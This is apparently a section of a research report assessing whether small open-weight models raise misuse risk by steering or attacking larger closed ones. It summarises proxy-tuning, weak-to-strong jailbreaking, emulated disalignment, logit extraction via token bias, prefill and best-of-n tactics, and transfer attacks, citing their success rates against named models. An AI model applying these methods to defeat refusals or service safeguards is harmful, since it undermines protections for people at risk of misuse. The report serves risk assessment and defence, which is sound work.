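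In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove the requirement more exactly. Computers store text as bytes. An English letter normally takes one byte and a Chinese character three. There are 256 possible bytes, and they are the same for every model. Their program converts each model's probabilities for tokens into probabilities for the next byte. For example, the chance that the next letter is "j" is the sum of the chances of all the tokens that would put a "j" there. Once every model has a score for each byte, the program does the usual addition and subtraction, chooses a byte and repeats.

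This is difficult because the text may stop in the middle of a token. After the letters "hypot", a model might be partway through one long token or about to start a new one, and several ways of splitting the text could lead to the same next letter. Adding up every possible split would take far too long. Hayase and colleagues showed that, for the most common kind of vocabulary, only a small and bounded number of splits near the end of the text can still matter, so the program tracks only those.

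They tested this by steering an untuned Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion parameters with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models from a different developer. The Llama model's score on grade-school maths problems rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, while the tuned OLMo model scored 51.9% on its own. On a broad test of knowledge, the Llama model's score rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, compared with 35.2% for the tuned OLMo model. On open-ended instructions, the steered model only matched the tuned OLMo model. The maths and knowledge results are among the clearest cases of a combination outperforming both of its parts, although the "large" model is small by this report's definition.

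Byte-level sampling is slower, because the program chooses each byte separately and an English token averages four to five characters. It also works with only one kind of vocabulary, though most current open-weight models use that kind. It still requires the large model's probabilities for every possible next token. A mismatched vocabulary is therefore no longer a reliable barrier to steering, but limited access to those probabilities still is.

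### Why the same arithmetic weakens refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse by tuning it, so refusal training also changes the model's logits. Someone who has a small model that refuses and a version that doesn't can compute how removing the refusals changed the logits. They can then use the formula above to add that difference to the logits of a large model that its developer has already trained to refuse, which should make the large model less likely to refuse.

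In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a reason why this works. They compared Llama 2 models that refused harmful requests with one that no longer did, and measured how much their token probabilities differed at each point in an answer. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and then shrank. A safe model tends to refuse in its opening words, but it will often continue an answer that has already begun. The safe and unsafe models also shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, so even the safe model often had a compliant continuation among its top choices.

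The small models matter most at the start of an answer. After that, the difference between their predictions approaches zero, and the large model writes the rest mostly from its own abilities. The attack could be more harmful than using the unsafe small model alone, because a more capable model does most of the writing.

Zhao and colleagues tried the attack on five open-weight models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, using two sets of harmful requests. It succeeded at least 99% of the time on every model and both sets. It almost completely defeated the refusal training of Llama 2 70B, where the success rate on the larger set rose from 0.2% to 99.2%. The other models were less safe to begin with. InternLM 20B, for instance, already had a success rate of 92.1% on the same set without any steering.

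The 99% figure is also weak evidence of what the large model contributed, because the unsafe 7-billion-parameter Llama model alone scored 96.5%. The change in the answers' content is better evidence. GPT-4 gave the small model's answers an average harmfulness score of 3.47, and the steered 70-billion-parameter model's answers 4.07. The steered answers also had limited overlap in wording with the small model's, which suggests that the large model wasn't just copying it. But a harmfulness score, like an attack success rate, doesn't establish that an answer is correct.

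Tests with maths questions, a harmless substitute, give better evidence on that point. In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to refuse maths questions, whose answers are easy to check. They used two 8-billion-parameter models to steer it, one with the same refusal training and one without. On competition problems of medium difficulty, the steered model got 56% right, compared with 37% for the small model without refusal training and 52% for the large model before it was trained to refuse. The steered model therefore kept more or less all of the large model's ability. But this refusal training was added for research, and it may have been easier to undo than a developer's full safety training.

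Newer safety training can make the attack harder. Lu and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, steering it with two versions of a 20-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues' original method succeeded less than 30% of the time, but a revised way of combining the models' predictions succeeded as often as the helper model did alone. The low rate was therefore at least partly due to the original method, and a developer couldn't count on it lasting. Zhao and colleagues also gave a 13-billion-parameter model extra training against harmful answers as a defence, but this lowered their attack's success rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

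### Turning safety training against itself

In these attacks, someone first has to obtain a small model without refusals. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack that needs no extra training. Developers often publish both an untuned model and its safety-tuned version. The attacker compares the two to find which words safety training made less likely, then makes the untuned model even more likely to choose those words. In tests on four families of open-weight models, this attack produced the highest rate of harmful responses in 43 of 48 comparisons with other methods that need no training. For the Llama 2 pair, the average rate rose from 21.3% for the untuned model alone to 37.0% with the attack.

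Zhou and colleagues argue that better safety training can backfire, because it gives an attacker a clearer direction to reverse. In their controlled experiments, making the safe model safer generally made the reversed model more harmful, but with the very safest models the attack worked much worse and tended to produce only brief replies.

Mitchell and colleagues had already shown a benign version of this control. They tuned one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed the changes from each tuning in varying proportions to adjust a model's behaviour while it was running. This let the user make the model more or less harmless.

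Zhou and colleagues' work is limited evidence that small models can unlock larger ones, because its main experiments combined models of about the same size, mostly 7 billion parameters. The untuned model was also already public and had no safety training to overcome. The method matters here mainly because it shows that an ordinary release may already provide the required difference between models, if the developer publishes both the tuned and untuned versions.

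### What the small models add when the large one is open

Together, the experiments support premise 2, that what a user gains from the small model carries over to the stronger one. Small models have changed the behaviour of larger models, in some cases ten or more times their size, and in the best cases the large model kept its own abilities. The effect is less reliable for specialised skills, and newer refusal training may resist the simplest version of the technique. In all the main experiments, the researchers could read and alter the large model's full probabilities before sampling.

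But the large models were all open-weight, so a user could also have fine-tuned them directly to stop refusing. Zhao and colleagues did this with Llama 2 13B, and the tuned model scored 93.7% on the larger set of harmful requests, compared with 99.4% for the steered one. Either figure would be enough for most purposes, so misusing the large models did not require the small ones.

The small models mainly reduce the computing resources needed for training. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, and those of two 7-billion-parameter models add 28. Fully fine-tuning the large model normally requires roughly another 140 gigabytes for the gradients alone, and more for the training program. Proxy-tuning avoids this, and the same small pair can steer several large models. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who has the resources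 to fine-tune a Falcon model of 7 billion parameters but not the version with 180 billion.

Proxy-tuning avoids fine-tuning the large model, but someone still has to run it, which rules out most home users. The two small models also have to run for every token, whereas fine-tuning is done once. Zhao and colleagues put the extra computation at about 20% for a 7-billion-parameter pair steering a 70-billion-parameter model. Users can also tune a large model directly with less computation than full fine-tuning by training only a small number of parameters. One such method, LoRA, beat plain proxy-tuning on all four large models that Xie and colleagues tested. For many people, downloading a large model whose refusals someone else has already removed would be easier still.

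A closed model changes this comparison, because its users can't tune the weights themselves. Two small models might then give users a kind of control that the service withholds, but only if the service reveals enough of its model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, but only in a restricted multiple-choice trial. Zhao and colleagues left closed models to future work and described their attack on such models as "theoretically feasible but unverified".

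## Guided decoding and what closed services still expose

The GPT-3.5 trial tested whether proxy-tuning could bring a closed model up to date. OpenAI had reportedly trained that version on data up to September 2021. Liu and colleagues gave it 3,531 multiple-choice questions that news sites had published between June 2022 and December 2023. For the tuned small model, they trained Llama 2 7B on articles that a Google search returned for those same questions. This took less computation than training on general web text from after 2021, but it also made the test easier and less realistic.

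OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and it always started a new answer, so a program couldn't pick one token and have GPT-3.5 continue from there. Liu and colleagues therefore asked only for the letter of the correct option, which is a single token, and shifted the scores of A, B, C and D. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

That is about 80 more correct answers, a statistically significant difference. Both small models were much weaker than GPT-3.5. Llama 2 7B scored 28.4% before the extra training, barely better than guessing, and 37.2% after it. Only about a quarter of that improvement carried over to GPT-3.5, even with training articles chosen to match the questions. The trial also did not test refusals. It showed that an outsider can steer a commercial model's choice of one token, which is much less than getting it to write an answer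 it would otherwise refuse to give.

### Tokens, chunks and whole answers

Proxy-tuning is a form of guided decoding, in which an outside model steers or selects another model's output. Guided decoding methods differ in how often the outside model intervenes, which determines what they need from the service.

| When the small model intervenes | What happens | What the service must provide |
|---|---|---|
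| At every token | A program combines the small model's scores with the large model's to choose the next token | Log-probabilities or a way to bias tokens, and the ability to continue a partial answer |
| After every chunk, such as a sentence | The large model writes several possible chunks, and the program keeps the best one and has the large model continue from it | Text, and the ability to continue a partial answer |
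| Once, at the end | The large model writes several complete answers, and the program keeps the best one | Text only |

A program can guide a closed model at every token in two ways. If the service returns log-probabilities, the program can add the difference between the two small models' logits to them, choose a token and send the text back with that token attached. If the service accepts token biases, the program can send the difference as biases for the service to add. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, describes a setting that lets a customer assign a token a bias between −100 and 100, which the service adds to the token's logit before sampling. A bias near −100 should ban the token, and one near 100 should force the model to choose it.

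But the customer sets these biases once per request, and the difference between the small models changes with every token. The program would need to send a new request for each token, with the unfinished answer attached, so a 500-token answer would take 500 requests.

Guidance by chunk or by whole answer doesn't need the large model's scores, because the small models can score text after the large model has written it. One way to do this is to compare how probable the tuned and untuned small models find the text:

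$$\text{score}(y) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(y) - \log p_{\text{untuned}}(y)$$

Here $y$ is the candidate text, and the score is high if tuning made the small model much more likely to write it. Suppose the tuned model gives one candidate a log-probability of −40 and the untuned model gives it −52, for a score of 12. The two models give a second candidate −35 and −38, for a score of 3. The program keeps the first candidate, even though the tuned model gives the second a higher probability, because tuning raised the first one's log-probability more. The scoring and selection run on the user's own computer. The closed model can have a different vocabulary, since the small models split its text into their own tokens.

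### How token bias exposed a model's full scores

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could use token bias to work out the scores for a model's whole vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, even when the service returned log-probabilities for only the top five. A customer could add a large bias to a few unlikely tokens to push them into the top five, read their log-probabilities, and subtract the bias. The customer could then repeat this with other tokens until the whole vocabulary was covered.

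Carlini and colleagues used the scores, or logits, to study the models' internal design. A language model's final layer computes logits by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a large matrix. If the list has 2,048 entries, no more than 2,048 sets of logits can be linearly independent, however many a customer collects. Counting the independent sets gives the length of the list, and further calculation recovers the matrix up to certain symmetries. The team extracted the final layers of two small OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

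The recovered scores were also, in principle, what proxy-tuning needs. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and each request would have revealed the scores of about four, so a full set would have taken about 25,000 requests for every token of the answer. A program might have worked with scores for only a small fraction of the vocabulary, but it still could not have made the chat service continue a partial answer.

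OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to make the attack harder. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences, including removing token bias or replacing it with a list of banned tokens. They acknowledged that token bias had legitimate uses, such as imitating fine-tuning, as proxy-tuning does.

### Log-probabilities on reasoning models

OpenAI scheduled the GPT-3.5 version from the trial for shutdown in September 2024. Access narrowed further when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Early reasoning models generally didn't accept requests for log-probabilities or token bias. OpenAI's reference page still lists both settings, with a warning that support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

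OpenAI then partly reversed course. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5 rejected requests for log-probabilities with an error message about reasoning models. GPT-5.1 returned some when they switched reasoning off, although OpenAI hadn't announced this as a feature. One user could get log-probabilities for the top five tokens from GPT-5.1, but requests for more than one failed on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 returned the top 20, while its smaller version still produced an error. These are customers' own tests, and they suggest that access varied between models and sometimes changed over time for the same model.

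In July 2026, OpenAI let customers switch reasoning off on all versions of GPT-5.6. In September, it removed that option from its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, which also doesn't support log-probabilities or a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the other GPT-6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning is off, which implies that log-probabilities are available when it is off.

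| Model | Release date in 2026 | Can customers turn reasoning off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Apparently not | Probably not |

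The last row is the least certain. It relies on TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026), a listing in a software directory, for the claim that neither model can run without reasoning. If that is true, and if OpenAI has kept its GPT-6 rule, they don't return log-probabilities either.

The exceptions are of limited use for steering a closed frontier system. Turning reasoning off removes some of the ability that made the closed model worth steering. Steering also requires a way to continue a partial answer, as well as log-probabilities. Without one, Liu and colleagues were limited to single letters. OpenAI used to offer a text-completion service that continued any text a customer sent, but the new model isn't available through it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

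Reasoning also makes this kind of steering harder, because a model's reasoning can commit it to refusing before it starts its answer. To change that outcome, an outside program would have to steer the reasoning as well, and companies restrict access to the reasoning text.

### Prefilled answers and sampling settings

Anthropic used to give its customers a different kind of control, called prefill, which let them write the opening words of Claude's answer and have Claude continue from there. Guidance by chunk requires this access so that a program can keep the best chunk so far and send it back as the opening of the answer.

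Prefill, which lets a customer write the opening of a model's answer, may also help them get past the point where a refusal is most likely, because a safe model will often continue an answer that has already begun. But people can write a few opening words without a small model, so this weakness is little evidence that small models add to the risk.

Anthropic has since removed the feature from at least some models. *Anthropic's Claude Platform release notes (2026)* list, under 7 October, changes that can break code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 when it is run on its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5. Requests that prefill the answer can now return an error, as can requests that set temperature or either of two other sampling settings that restrict the draw to the most likely tokens. Haiku 5.5 is a model for fast, high-volume work, so the entry isn't direct evidence about Anthropic's most capable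 models.

Older models can keep the older controls. In an entry from November, Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack its watermark, a hidden sign that AI wrote the text, if a customer has changed the sampling settings. This implies that the model still accepts those settings. Anthropic has also added a check to its newest models. The service rejects a request that sends back reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 if the customer has edited any of the conversation that came before that reasoning.

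A customer can still paste an unfinished text into an ordinary message and ask the model to continue it. The model treats the text as part of a request, and may reword it, start over or refuse. Any classifiers the company runs on incoming requests also check each attempt.

### Choosing among finished answers

When a service returns only text, a small model can still rank complete answers. Companies can't easily prevent this, because it only requires asking the same question several times.

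The best-known test of this approach on a closed model is *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, the group behind *Emulated Disalignment*. It used a tuned 7-billion-parameter model and its untuned version to choose among a larger model's outputs with the score described above. The test measured how often the chosen answers to ordinary instructions beat GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. This win rate rose from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a closed model, and from 34.4% to 37.9% for the open-weight Llama 3 70B Instruct. The small models' own answers won only about 10% of the time, so the small models could help select better answers than they could write.

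The method normally works chunk by chunk, but it can also rank whole answers by treating each one as a single chunk. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct suited the chunked version because it was built to continue text. A service that starts every answer afresh allows only the ranking of whole answers. The gains were also in the quality of answers to harmless instructions, which the model was willing to give anyway.

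Ranking can raise the chance of a harmful answer only by a limited factor. If a model gives an answer with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ attempts is at most $np$, so choosing the best of 128 answers can't make any answer more than 128 times as likely. Proxy-tuning has no such limit, as the unusual answer marker in the Llama 2 tests showed.

Suppose each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of avoiding a refusal. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts avoids it is $1-(1-p)^n$. OpenAI sets the maximum at 128 answers per request, for models that support the setting, and the formula then gives these results:

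| Chance that a single answer is not a refusal | Chance that at least one of 128 is not |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0 |

If every answer is a refusal, the small model can only choose among refusals. Assuming that the attempts are independent also overstates the attacker's chances, because an input classifier that blocks a request blocks all 128 attempts. The user may also be unable to make the attempts more varied, since some models no longer accept a custom temperature.

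If only one answer gets through, the user hardly needs a small model to find it, because anyone can tell an answer from a refusal by reading it. The small model is more useful if the closed system has complied several times and the user wants the best answer. But a weak model may be a poor judge of technical detail, since the graders in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry tests missed many planted mistakes.

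Repeated attempts also cost money and attract attention. OpenAI charges for every answer it generates, including those the customer discards. In September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for immediate refusals in three categories where it measures few false alarms, including biology. Sending the same refused request hundreds of times also gives Anthropic a lot of evidence. In October it introduced profiles that let a platform identify which of its customers sent each request, so that Anthropic can restrict one person without cutting off the whole platform.

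### Where this leaves premise 3

Premise 3 was that the closed service exposes what the method needs. For token-by-token guidance, the premise is false for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and probably for GPT-6.2. It is only partly true for the OpenAI models that can run without reasoning, since they may return some log-probabilities but still start each answer from the beginning. Chunk-by-chunk guidance needs prefill or something like it, which Claude Haiku 5.5 no longer reliably accepts. Ranking finished answers needs only text, so the premise holds on every service, but ranking is the least effective method against refusals.

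These services therefore now block the methods that almost completely overcame refusals on open-weight models. This is good evidence that proxy-tuning doesn't currently work against the most capable OpenAI models. It is weaker evidence about closed systems in general, because each company sets its own limits. Google, for example, may set different limits for Gemini 4. If a frontier service returned detailed scores and continued partial answers, the premise would be true for that service.

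The protection also depends on product decisions that a company can reverse. OpenAI blocked log-probabilities on GPT-5, then allowed some on GPT-5.1 without announcing it. It let customers turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol, then removed the option a week later with GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer who releases a small model today can't recall it if a closed service widens its access next year. Treating current limits as permanent could therefore understate the risk, although the company that widened access would be better able to undo the damage than the small model's developer.

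### What ordinary customers lose

Most people who want these controls have harmless reasons. A business sorting documents with a model can use log-probabilities as a rough measure of the model's confidence in each label. A low temperature helps with testing software and repeating experiments. Prefill lets a programmer start an answer in the right format, and token bias can keep an unwanted word out of it.

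Some of these uses have replacements. OpenAI's structured outputs do one of the jobs of prefill by forcing an answer to fit a format the customer has defined. Repeatability is harder to replace, because OpenAI has also deprecated its seed setting, which made the same request more likely to return the same answer. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers try to work out which settings each model accepts. The person who started the thread on GPT-5.2 reported that a request for log-probabilities at a temperature of zero, which used to work, had begun to return an unexplained server error.

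Outside evaluators lose information too, and so do people who want to adapt a closed model but can't afford to train a large one. For this reason, Liu and colleagues ended their paper by asking developers to share output probabilities. A company that agreed would restore much of what an attacker needs for proxy-tuning, because the same probabilities can be used to update a model's knowledge or to weaken its refusals.

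## Attacks built on small models and tried on closed ones

Token-by-token guidance fails against the most capable OpenAI models because the service must support it throughout an answer. In attack transfer, someone develops an attack on an open model, called the surrogate, and sends only the finished attack to the closed system, as an ordinary request. Withholding log-probabilities doesn't stop this. The method depends mainly on premise 2, because an attack that works on the surrogate may fail on the closed target. In recent tests on closed models, success rates have ranged from 0% to 90%.

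### Searching for attacks in private

Anyone who holds a model's weights can use gradients to search for attacks. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's parameters, but an attacker can use them to compute how the model's answer would change if each part of the input changed. The attacker is usually looking for extra text that makes the model more likely to begin answering a harmful request. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so a program uses the gradient to pick out promising replacements, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting text often reads as gibberish.

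Open weights also let people search for attacks privately. A person can test an attack thousands of times on their own computer without facing a classifier or losing an account. The same search on a closed service would give the service's developer a long record of failed attacks.

Some searches don't use gradients. Instead, one model writes attacks, another grades the answers, and a program keeps the best attempts as starting points for the next round. This also works through a closed service, but the company can then see every failed attempt.

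### Why an attack can work on a second model

Developers train models on overlapping collections of public text, so models from different companies may learn to process a request in similar ways. An attack that exploits such a similarity can then work on a model the attacker has never examined. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this idea on 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

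They first needed a measure of similarity. As a model processes a prompt, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, called internal representations. Comparing two models' lists number by number would be meaningless, because each model arranges them in its own way. Angell and colleagues instead checked whether two models treat the same prompts as alike. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations in each model, then measured how far the two groups overlapped:

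$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbours the two models share}}{\text{all neighbours in either model}}$$

If two models share 50 of a prompt's 100 neighbours, there are 150 different neighbours in total, and the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

The team then ran 10,329 attack prompts on every model, collected ten answers to each, and had GPT-4o-mini grade how harmful and useful the answers were. The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer.

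That correlation could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues also made models more similar by training a surrogate on a target's answers to harmless prompts, a form of distillation. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, attacks from the trained surrogate worked better on the target than attacks from the original surrogate. An attacker could therefore improve a surrogate without sending the target any harmful requests.

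The targets were all open-weight models without external safeguards, so the experiments are better evidence of why transfer happens than of how often it succeeds against a closed frontier system. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers as a defence, and closed frontier systems usually have them.

### From universal attacks to patchy transfer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced a gradient search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and reported that attack text it found on open models also worked on closed commercial ones.

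Other researchers soon had trouble finding such broad transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade and colleagues found that attacks of this type transferred poorly and inconsistently between open models. Schaeffer and colleagues had a similar result with images in *Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models* (2024). Angell and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that transfer is unpredictable, especially against models with heavy safety training.

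A recent rerun of GCG also supports this. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GCG with their own improved gradient search. They used Vicuna 7B, an open chat model from 2023, as the surrogate and searched for a single piece of text that would work when added to any harmful request. GPT-4 Turbo checked the answers for harm, and people made the final decision.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
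|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The 82% rate shows that a small surrogate can produce an effective attack on a closed model. But the same text almost always failed on the other three targets, and all four models are now several generations old. The test set also included the 25 requests that Xu and colleagues had used to develop the text, which probably raised the rates somewhat.

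GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been so much more vulnerable because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, so Vicuna had learned partly from OpenAI's models. Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment suggests that such training makes transfer more likely. If so, the 82% may be a poor guide to how often attacks transfer between models without that connection.

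Attacks transferred less well from a much smaller surrogate. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used GCG to attack Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and then tried the results on Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model they treated as a stand-in for a closed one. The attack succeeded on 99% of 200 harmful requests on the surrogate and 15% on the target, as graded by Llama 3.1 8B. The surrogate is Qwen2.5 0.5B in their results, but a different model with 8 billion parameters in their description of the setup.

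Small surrogates take less computation to attack. GCG needed about a twentieth as much computation to succeed on half of the requests with Qwen2.5 0.5B as with the 7-billion-parameter version. But with more computation on the small surrogate, success on the target rose quickly at first and then levelled off well below 50%. The surrogate and target came from the same developer, so a closed model from another company might have been harder to attack this way.

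The 15% also looks low compared with what people can do without a surrogate. Ready-made jailbreak templates worked on 86% of the requests within ten tries on Qwen3 4B, a smaller relative of the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't report the same test on Qwen3 8B, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests an attacker might have gained nothing from the small surrogate.

### A 120-billion-parameter surrogate

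The highest success rates on recent closed models come from attacks developed on a surrogate model far too large to count as small. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) developed attacks that put a harmful request at the end of an invented conversation. Using 50 harmful requests, they searched for attacks separately on each of four open-weight models, then tried each model's successful attacks on the other three. gpt-oss-120b scored the answers from 0 to 5. A score of 4 meant a nearly complete harmful answer, and the table counts 4 or 5 as a success.

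| Surrogate | Requests that succeeded on the surrogate within 10 tries | Transfer to Qwen3 8B | Transfer to gpt-oss-20b | Transfer to Llama 3.1 70B | Transfer to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

Attacks from Qwen3 8B, the only small model in the group, almost never worked on gpt-oss-120b, but attacks from gpt-oss-120b worked fairly well on the other models. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues therefore sent the 40 attacks that had received the top score on gpt-oss-120b, unchanged, to five closed models.

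| Closed target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% |

These results are good evidence that attacks can transfer from an open-weight model to closed ones, even those made by other companies. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, but the attacks worked as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5. They worked less often on Anthropic's models, which suggests that a developer can do a lot to resist them. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training, although an outsider can't easily tell whether the model itself or a separate classifier stopped an attack.

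The 70% figure is the share of 40 hand-picked attacks that worked, not the share of all harmful requests that GPT-5 would answer. The grader, gpt-oss-120b, was also the model on which the team had developed the attacks, and no people checked its scores. If it tends to overrate a certain type of answer, the search would have favoured attacks that produce that type. Angell and colleagues found that weak graders often count harmless answers as successes, and they cite research showing that jailbreaks can make a model's answers considerably less capable. The stricter column better reflects how often the attacks would work for someone who needs a complete and correct answer.

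### Resistance matters more than size

An 8-billion-parameter model was the most effective surrogate in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2026), although *ContextualJailbreak* seems to show that attackers need a large one. Nahin, Askari and colleagues attacked systems that write several answers and then select one. Their four main surrogates were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They tried the successful attacks on five closed models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Attacks from Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable target, while the highest success rate on o3-mini, an early reasoning model, was 34%.

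The two studies' findings on size probably differ because size isn't the main factor. Nahin and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 8B was also the hardest of their surrogates to attack. In one of their two setups, attacks succeeded on it 46.5% of the time, compared with at least 92.6% for the other three. Crude attacks can succeed on an easily broken model but tend to fail elsewhere, while the stronger attacks needed to break a resistant model have a better chance against a well-defended closed one.

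The *ContextualJailbreak* results fit this explanation. Its best surrogate, gpt-oss-120b, was the hardest to attack. Qwen3 8B was the easiest, and it was also among the easiest in Nahin and colleagues' tests. Llama 3.1 70B is the most informative case because it is large, yet attacks on it succeeded for 96% of requests within ten tries. Attacks developed on it worked on gpt-oss-120b only 6% of the time, compared with 24% for attacks developed on the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. Part of that difference may come from the similarity between the two gpt-oss models, which belong to the same family. Neither study varied resistance while holding everything else constant, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

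If this is right, a small model with strong refusal training could be more useful to an attacker than one with none. Zhou and colleagues similarly concluded that better safety training gave attackers using emulated disalignment a clearer direction to reverse. Developers who treat stronger refusals as purely protective when deciding whether to release a model would overlook this risk. The added risk from any new model may still be small, since resistant surrogates such as Llama 3.1 8B are already public.

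### Small models as attack writers

A small model can also write attacks for a person to send directly to a closed system. Most safety-trained models refuse to do this, but open weights let a user remove the refusals. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed them from 22 open-weight models. Each model wrote attacks, read the target's replies and tried again, up to 25 times for each of 50 harmful requests. They tested more than 600 combinations of attacker and target, including over 150 with closed targets such as o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A separate model that usually agrees with human graders judged which attempts succeeded.

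More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score into odds, so that 80% correct becomes 4 to 1, and compared the logarithms. For an attacker with score $a$, a target with score $t$ and a success rate $s$, their typical curve is:

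$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\left(\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right) - 0.79$$

The expression in large brackets is the capability gap. It is zero when attacker and target have the same score and negative when the target is stronger. For a target that scores 80%, the formula gives these predictions:

| Attacker's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 31% |
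| 90% | 65% |

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, and every closed target it faced was more capable. A small model attacking a frontier system would normally be near the top of this table, where any one request has little chance of success.

The curve is an average, and safety training can move a model well away from it. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. Attackers' scores on social-science questions predicted their success better than their scores on science and engineering did, perhaps because persuading a model takes some of the same skills as persuading a person. A small model trained to write attacks might therefore do better than its general score suggests. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

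A surrogate can also make up for a weak attack writer. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Qwen3 8B wrote all the attacks, including those that later worked on GPT-5. It had up to 100 tries at each request on a large surrogate, gpt-oss-120b, with a score after every try. *ContextualJailbreak* then tried only the best attacks on other models. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers had to learn from the closed target itself, so their curve may understate what a small writer can do for someone who can also run a large open-weight model.

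### Images that models misread

Attacks on images transfer much better, but they usually make the closed model misdescribe a picture. The attacker changes the picture in ways people barely notice, and the model then describes a scene the attacker chose. For example, it might describe a photo of an empty road as a busy market.

The surrogates are image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers a language model can use. Several are public, including versions of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. A program can change each pixel by a tiny amount, so gradients guide the search more precisely than they do with text. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three versions of CLIP to create altered images without querying the closed models during the search. Each image took about four minutes to produce on one gaming graphics card.

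The table compares their method, O-Attack, with M-Attack, a method from 2025 that used the same three encoders.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% |
| O-Attack | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% |
| O-Attack with half the maximum change per pixel | 52% | 40% | 53% |

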